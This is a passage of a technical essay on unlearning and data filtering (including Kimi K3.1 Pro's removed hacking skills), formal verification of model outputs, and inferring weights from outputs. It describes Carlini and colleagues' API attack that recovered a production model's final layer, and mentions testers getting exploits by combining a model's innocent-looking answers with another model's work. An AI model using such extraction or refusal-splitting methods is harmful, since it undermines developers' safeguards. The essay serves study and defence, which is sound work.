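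They then fine-tuned the scrubbed model on the two missing subjects and counted the updates it needed to tell them apart. The control was the same pre-trained model without any training on news subjects.

| Starting point | Updates needed | Accuracy on the other two subjects beforehand |
|---|---|---|
| Scrubbed | 252 on average | 96% |
| Never trained on the task | 75 on average | 34% |
| Random weights | More than 1,000 | 22% |

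The model that had never done the task learned it more than three times as fast as the scrubbed model relearned it. Slow relearning is therefore poor evidence of missing knowledge, because by that measure the scrubbed model would know less about the subjects than a model that had never trained on them. More likely, scrubbing left the weights in a state from which gradient descent makes slow progress. In one run, a function-preserving change cut the scrubbed model's relearning time from 280 updates to 25. Much of its resistance to relearning therefore had a cause other than missing information.

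The control is an imperfect match for the scrubbed model because it could not yet sort the other two subjects, so it had nothing to preserve and may have been easier to train. BERT's original training data may also have included news. Still, the model with random weights failed to learn the task within 1,000 updates, which suggests that general pre-training helped the control learn quickly. Filtering leaves most of that pre-training in place, so a filtered model may learn dangerous material quickly once an attacker supplies it.

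### Kimi K3.1 Pro

Moonshot, a Chinese AI company, used partial filtering on a far larger model in October 2026. Before publishing the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, it removed material related to cyberattacks from the training data, as Constantin reported in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026). The company also trained a version without these cuts. On Moonshot's own test of exploiting real software flaws, the uncut version solved 90.5% of the tasks and the released model solved 81%. The previous model, Kimi K3, had solved 33.3%.

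The cuts therefore doubled the failure rate, from 9.5% to 19%, but cancelled only about a sixth of the increase since Kimi K3. One reason may be that K3.1 Pro, unlike the Deep Ignorance models, was not trained from scratch. Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, explains that Moonshot removed security material from two later stages of training: the "mid-training" data and the reinforcement learning tasks. He takes the model's pre-trained base to be the same as Kimi K3's. Anything this base had already learned about security would have stayed in the weights.

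Hacking may also be harder to filter out than facts about viruses. Moonshot kept its general coding tasks, and skill at reading and writing code is much of what it takes to exploit a flaw. O'Brien and colleagues expect filtering to work for precise knowledge found in a small share of documents, but programming skill comes from an enormous number of them. Moonshot changed only the later stages of training, so its figures can't separate this explanation from the effect of the unfiltered base model.

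Moonshot justified the release by comparing K3.1 Pro with other models, much as OpenAI did for gpt-oss. According to Maier, the company does not want open-weight models to set new highs in hacking ability, and says that K3.1 Pro remains behind closed models that have been public for at least three months. Moonshot reports that DeepSeek's open-weight V4.1-Flash scores 85.7% on the same test, so the cuts lowered K3.1 Pro's score from above that model's to below it.

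## Proving output bounds from weights, and inferring weights from outputs

Moonshot's hacking scores, like most of the evidence about outputs so far, come from running a model on a sample of tasks. Someone who has the weights can sometimes prove a limit on the outputs for every input in a given set, which computer scientists call formal verification. Inferring weights from outputs matters because an attacker with only API access who could do it would then have the weights.

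### Interval bounds

Consider a network with two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each between −1 and 1, and two ReLU neurons:

h₁ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂), h₂ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂), y = h₁ + h₂

Suppose a developer wants to prove that the output y never exceeds 3. The simplest method, interval bound propagation, passes a range of values through the network instead of a single input. The sum x₁ + x₂ lies between −2 and 2, so h₁ lies between 0 and 2. The same is true of h₂, so y lies between 0 and 4.

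This bound is correct but too loose to prove the claim. The true maximum is 2, because h₁ reaches 2 only when x₂ is 1, and h₂ is then 0. Interval bounds ignore this connection and let x₂ take a different value for each neuron. *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (Vorobyov and Ilyushin, 2026) calls methods like this sound but incomplete, meaning that every claim they prove is true but they may fail to prove some true claims.

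A tighter method keeps track of the inputs. For z between −2 and 2, ReLU(z) is never more than (z + 2)/2. Applying this to both neurons gives

y ≤ (x₁ + x₂ + 2)/2 + (x₁ − x₂ + 2)/2 = x₁ + 2 ≤ 3

The two x₂ terms cancel, which proves the claim.

Another option is to cut the range of x₂ into strips and compute interval bounds for each. Two strips give a limit of 3, four give 2.5, and more strips bring it arbitrarily close to 2. But halving the range of every input in a network with 100 inputs produces 2¹⁰⁰ boxes. Good verifiers choose their cuts carefully, but verification is NP-complete for ReLU networks, and the methods that always reach an answer can take exponential time.

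Interval bounds also get looser with depth. To save memory, Vorobyov and Ilyushin used them for some hidden layers in place of tighter bounds. The final bounds shifted by up to 5.6 in a four-layer network for handwritten digits and by up to 792 in a six-layer one.

How easy it is to prove a bound on a network's output depends on the network's weights as well as the function it computes. A network that computes ReLU(x) − ReLU(x) with two identical neurons always outputs 0, but for x between −1 and 1 its interval bounds are −1 and 1. Setting both outgoing weights to 0 leaves the function unchanged and makes the bounds exact. A developer can therefore train a network to be easy to verify. Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018) trained image classifiers this way in *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models* and got tight interval bounds, although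 such bounds can be quite weak for ordinary networks.

Most work of this kind proves local robustness, which means that a classifier gives the same label to every input within a small distance of a particular one. This has to be proved separately for each input.

### Shorter proofs from understanding the model

Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, instead proved how accurate a model is over all its possible inputs. They trained 151 very small transformers, the type of network behind most language models, to read four numbers from 0 to 63 and output the largest. Running a model on all 64⁴ possible inputs, or about 16.8 million, is a valid proof and gives an average accuracy of 99.92%, but the number of inputs grows exponentially with their length.

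To find shorter proofs, the researchers worked out how the models solve the task. Each model has a single attention head, which takes a weighted average of information from the four positions. The order of the numbers hardly matters, but the weight on a number grows by a factor of about 3.4 for each increase of 1 in its value, so the largest number usually dominates the average. The model then copies the number with the most weight.

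Because attention takes an average, a model that is right on certain simple inputs must also be right on mixtures of them. For example, a model must answer 40 on the input 5, 9, 40, 12 if it answers 40 on every sequence that ends in 12, has 40 as its largest number, and contains at most one other number, either 5 or 9. A proof therefore only needs to check sequences with at most three different numbers. Gross and colleagues call this the cubic proof because the computation it requires grows with the cube of the number of possible tokens.

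Even shorter proofs use more of the mechanism. For example, numbers far below the largest get very little attention, so a proof can treat each of them as if it were the most harmful one.

| Proof | Arithmetic operations | Accuracy it guarantees |
|---|---|---|
| Run every input | about 140 trillion | 99.92% |
| Cubic | about 34 million | 95.3% |
| Sub-cubic | about 2 million | 70.2% |
| Sub-cubic, without regrouping terms | about 2 million | 34.9% |

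All four rows describe the same models. The cubic proof needs about four million times less computation than running every input and weakens the bound by less than five points. The sub-cubic proof needs 16 times less computation than the cubic proof but weakens the bound by another 25 points.

The last two rows differ because of the problem that made the interval bounds loose. Suppose one part of a model adds y, a number between 0 and 10, to a score, and another part subtracts the same y. The total is always 0, but adding the worst case of each part gives −10. Grouping the terms that depend on y before finding the worst case avoids this, and a similar trick doubled the guaranteed accuracy.

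Gross and colleagues could not remove the problem entirely, because parts of the weights look like noise, with no pattern they could describe. A proof has to assume that the errors from these parts combine in the worst possible way. A hundred errors of size 0.01 with random signs typically add up to about 0.1, but without information about their signs, a proof must allow for a total of 1. In some of the shortest proofs, the guaranteed accuracy fell almost to zero.

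Even the good bounds are averages. A guarantee of 95.3% allows errors on almost 800,000 of the 16.8 million inputs, which would be enough for an attacker who can choose the inputs.

### Proofs about larger models

By late 2026, researchers had proved results about much larger models, but the claims were narrower. *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026) tries to automate the approach of Gross and colleagues. It uses a crosscoder, a tool that describes a network's activity at many layers with one shared set of features, and outlines how to turn that description into a proof. For a language model with 33 million weights, the method gave useful bounds within single feed-forward layers but none for the whole model. The possible error can grow with every layer, as in the layer-by-layer bound of Bernstein and colleagues.

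In *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026), Zhang, Huang and colleagues gave guarantees for the whole of GPT-2 small, which has 124 million weights, but only for tiny changes to the input. A language model turns each token into a list of numbers, and they let each of those numbers move by up to 0.002. For 45 of 50 prompts, they certified that the model's top choice for the next token would stay ahead of the other 19 likeliest tokens, but for only 20 prompts could they certify this against the full vocabulary. The guarantee also relies partly on measurement, because it uses an error estimated from samples and doubled for safety. By their own calibration, changes of this size are only 3–7% of the distance to the nearest different token, so the certified region contains no other text and the guarantee does not extend to a reworded prompt.

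*BEAVER* (Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues, 2025) handles models with up to 70 billion weights by bounding the chance of an acceptable reply to one prompt at a time. Its program explores the tree of possible replies, starting with the most probable branches, and adds up the probabilities of the acceptable and unacceptable replies it finds. If these total 70% and 5% so far, the chance of an acceptable reply must be between 70% and 95%. Further exploration narrows the range, which is valid whenever the program stops.

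The tests covered five models and 300 prompts designed to provoke toxic text, with replies of at most 32 tokens. A prompt counted as risky if the chance of a toxic reply was above 10%. For Llama-3.3-70B, the program proved 279 prompts risky and one safe. For Qwen3-4B, it proved 54 risky and 142 safe. Each prompt took about two minutes. Longer replies are much harder to check because the number of branches grows exponentially with length.

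In *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models*, Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (2026) also study one prompt at a time, but they steer the search towards harmful replies. Adding up the probabilities of the harmful replies found gives a proven lower bound on the chance of harm. This can show that a model is unsafe on a prompt even when random sampling finds no harmful replies, but it can never show that the model is safe.

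### Why "never helps with a weapon" is hard to state

A developer who wanted to prove that a model never helps anyone build a weapon would first have to state that claim mathematically, and every part of it is hard to define.

The word "never" is too strong for almost any language model, because the model gives every possible next token a probability above zero. Unless the software cuts off unlikely tokens, every possible text has some chance of appearing, including a correct set of instructions. The theorem would have to limit the probability instead, and someone would have to decide how low that limit should be when millions of people can try repeatedly.

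The claim also has to cover every prompt. Agarwal, Faizi and colleagues (2026) point out in *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* that a verifier who treats the model as a black box may have to query every token sequence up to the maximum length. A verifier who looks inside the model could avoid this, as Gross and colleagues did, but they understood their models almost completely and their task had one right answer.

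"Helps" is probably the hardest part to define. Nobody can list every harmful reply, so Nazeri and colleagues let a classifier or a human judge decide. Wadhwa and colleagues use a toxicity classifier, and accept that harmfulness has "no complete formal specification". The theorem is then about what the classifier would flag. If the classifier misses harmful instructions written in an unusual style, even a perfect proof won't rule them out.

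Whether a reply helps someone cause harm also depends on things outside the reply. Testers of Fable 5.1, for example, got exploits by combining its innocent-looking answers with another model's work. A developer can prove narrower statements, such as an upper bound on the probability that a reply to a given prompt contains an address from a fixed list. These statements are useful where the list captures the harm.

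### When the function fixes the weights

Outputs can never fully determine the weights of a ReLU network, because reordering or rescaling its neurons doesn't change the outputs. But in some networks, these are the only changes to the weights that leave the outputs the same.

The two-neuron network is one of them. Its graph consists of flat pieces that meet in creases along the lines x₁ + x₂ = 0 and x₁ − x₂ = 0, where one of the neurons switches on. Any other network with two neurons in one hidden layer must have its creases in the same places to compute the same function. This fixes each neuron's incoming weights and bias up to a common factor. Because the output is zero when x₁ is sufficiently negative, each neuron must be off on that side of its crease. The change in slope at the crease then fixes the outgoing weight. Only the order and scale of the neurons remain unknown.

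Phuong and Lampert (2020), in *Functional vs. Parametric Equivalence of ReLU Networks*, used the geometry of such boundaries to study deeper networks. For each architecture in which no layer is wider than the one before it, they constructed a network whose function determines its weights up to reordering and rescaling.

But not every network with such an architecture has the property. If all of a neuron's outgoing weights are zero, its incoming weights can take any value without affecting the output. *Functional Dimension of Feedforward ReLU Neural Networks* (2022) shows that the amount of this freedom varies across weight space.

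The theorem also assumes knowledge of the whole function, but a finite test gives its values only at the tested inputs. Suppose a tester tries the two-neuron network on a million inputs, none with x₁ above 5. Adding a third neuron that contributes 1,000 × ReLU(x₁ − 5) would change none of the results but would raise the output by 1,000 at x₁ = 6. A neuron like this exists for any finite set of test inputs.

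Someone who knows that the network has only two neurons can rule out a third, and could then find both creases with a modest number of well-chosen queries. *An Embedding of ReLU Networks and an Analysis of their Identifiability* (2021) studies when a finite set of inputs is enough for this kind of recovery. Rolnick and Kording showed in 2020 that such recovery is also possible in practice for some deeper ReLU networks, using only queries. An attacker who does this has the advantage over an ordinary safety test of knowing the architecture and being able to choose each query based on earlier answers.

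### Part of a commercial model's weights

Language models are much harder targets because they take tokens instead of continuous numbers, contain attention layers and other parts that the earlier methods can't handle, and are far larger. Even so, *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (Carlini, Paleka and colleagues, 2024) recovered part of the weights of commercial models through OpenAI's ordinary API, with the company's permission.

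Carlini and colleagues obtained the entire final layer of two older models, ada and babbage, for under $20. This layer turns the model's last internal representation into a score for each token. OpenAI confirmed that the result was nearly identical to the real weights, apart from an unknown linear transformation. A similar ambiguity appears in the toy model abx, whose outputs determine the product ab but not a or b. Carlini and colleagues prove that for a standard transformer, no method using only these outputs could recover the layer exactly.

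For GPT-3.5 Turbo, they recovered only the width (the number of values in the internal representation), which they withheld at OpenAI's request. They estimated that recovering the whole final layer of one version would have cost under $2,000 in queries, but did not attempt it.

The final layer is a small part of a model. In the open model LLaMA 7B, it has 4,096 × 32,000 weights, or about 131 million, roughly 2% of the total. Carlini and colleagues saw no obvious way to extend their attack beyond this layer and no immediate practical use for the attack as it stood.

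OpenAI and Google changed their APIs in response, to block the attack or make it more expensive. Carlini and colleagues had suggested defences including limits on the options that let customers adjust and view token probabilities, especially on using both together. Honest customers also use these options, for example to restrict a model's answers to a certain format.

### How firm the line between API access and weights is

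Golatkar and colleagues left open whether unlimited queries could reveal as much about deleted data as the weights do. For the networks that Phuong and Lampert construct, exact answers to unlimited queries would in principle reveal everything about the weights except the order and scale of the neurons. An attacker could then run and fine-tune a working copy, much like someone who had the original weights. So a developer of a small ReLU network that returns precise outputs should not assume that its weights are secret just because nobody can download them.

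The weights of large language models have been much harder to infer from outputs. Someone with 2% of the weights cannot run the model themselves, remove its refusals or test whether unlearned knowledge comes back, so they still have to attack through the API, though with some extra information. Distillation and theft of the weights file are more practical threats.

Outsiders can infer less about a model's weights when its API returns less, so providers have good reason to restrict token probabilities. But this also makes it harder for outsiders to prove anything about the model. BEAVER needs those probabilities at every step, so Wadhwa and colleagues say it works for open-weight models and for developers checking their own models, but not for models behind an API.
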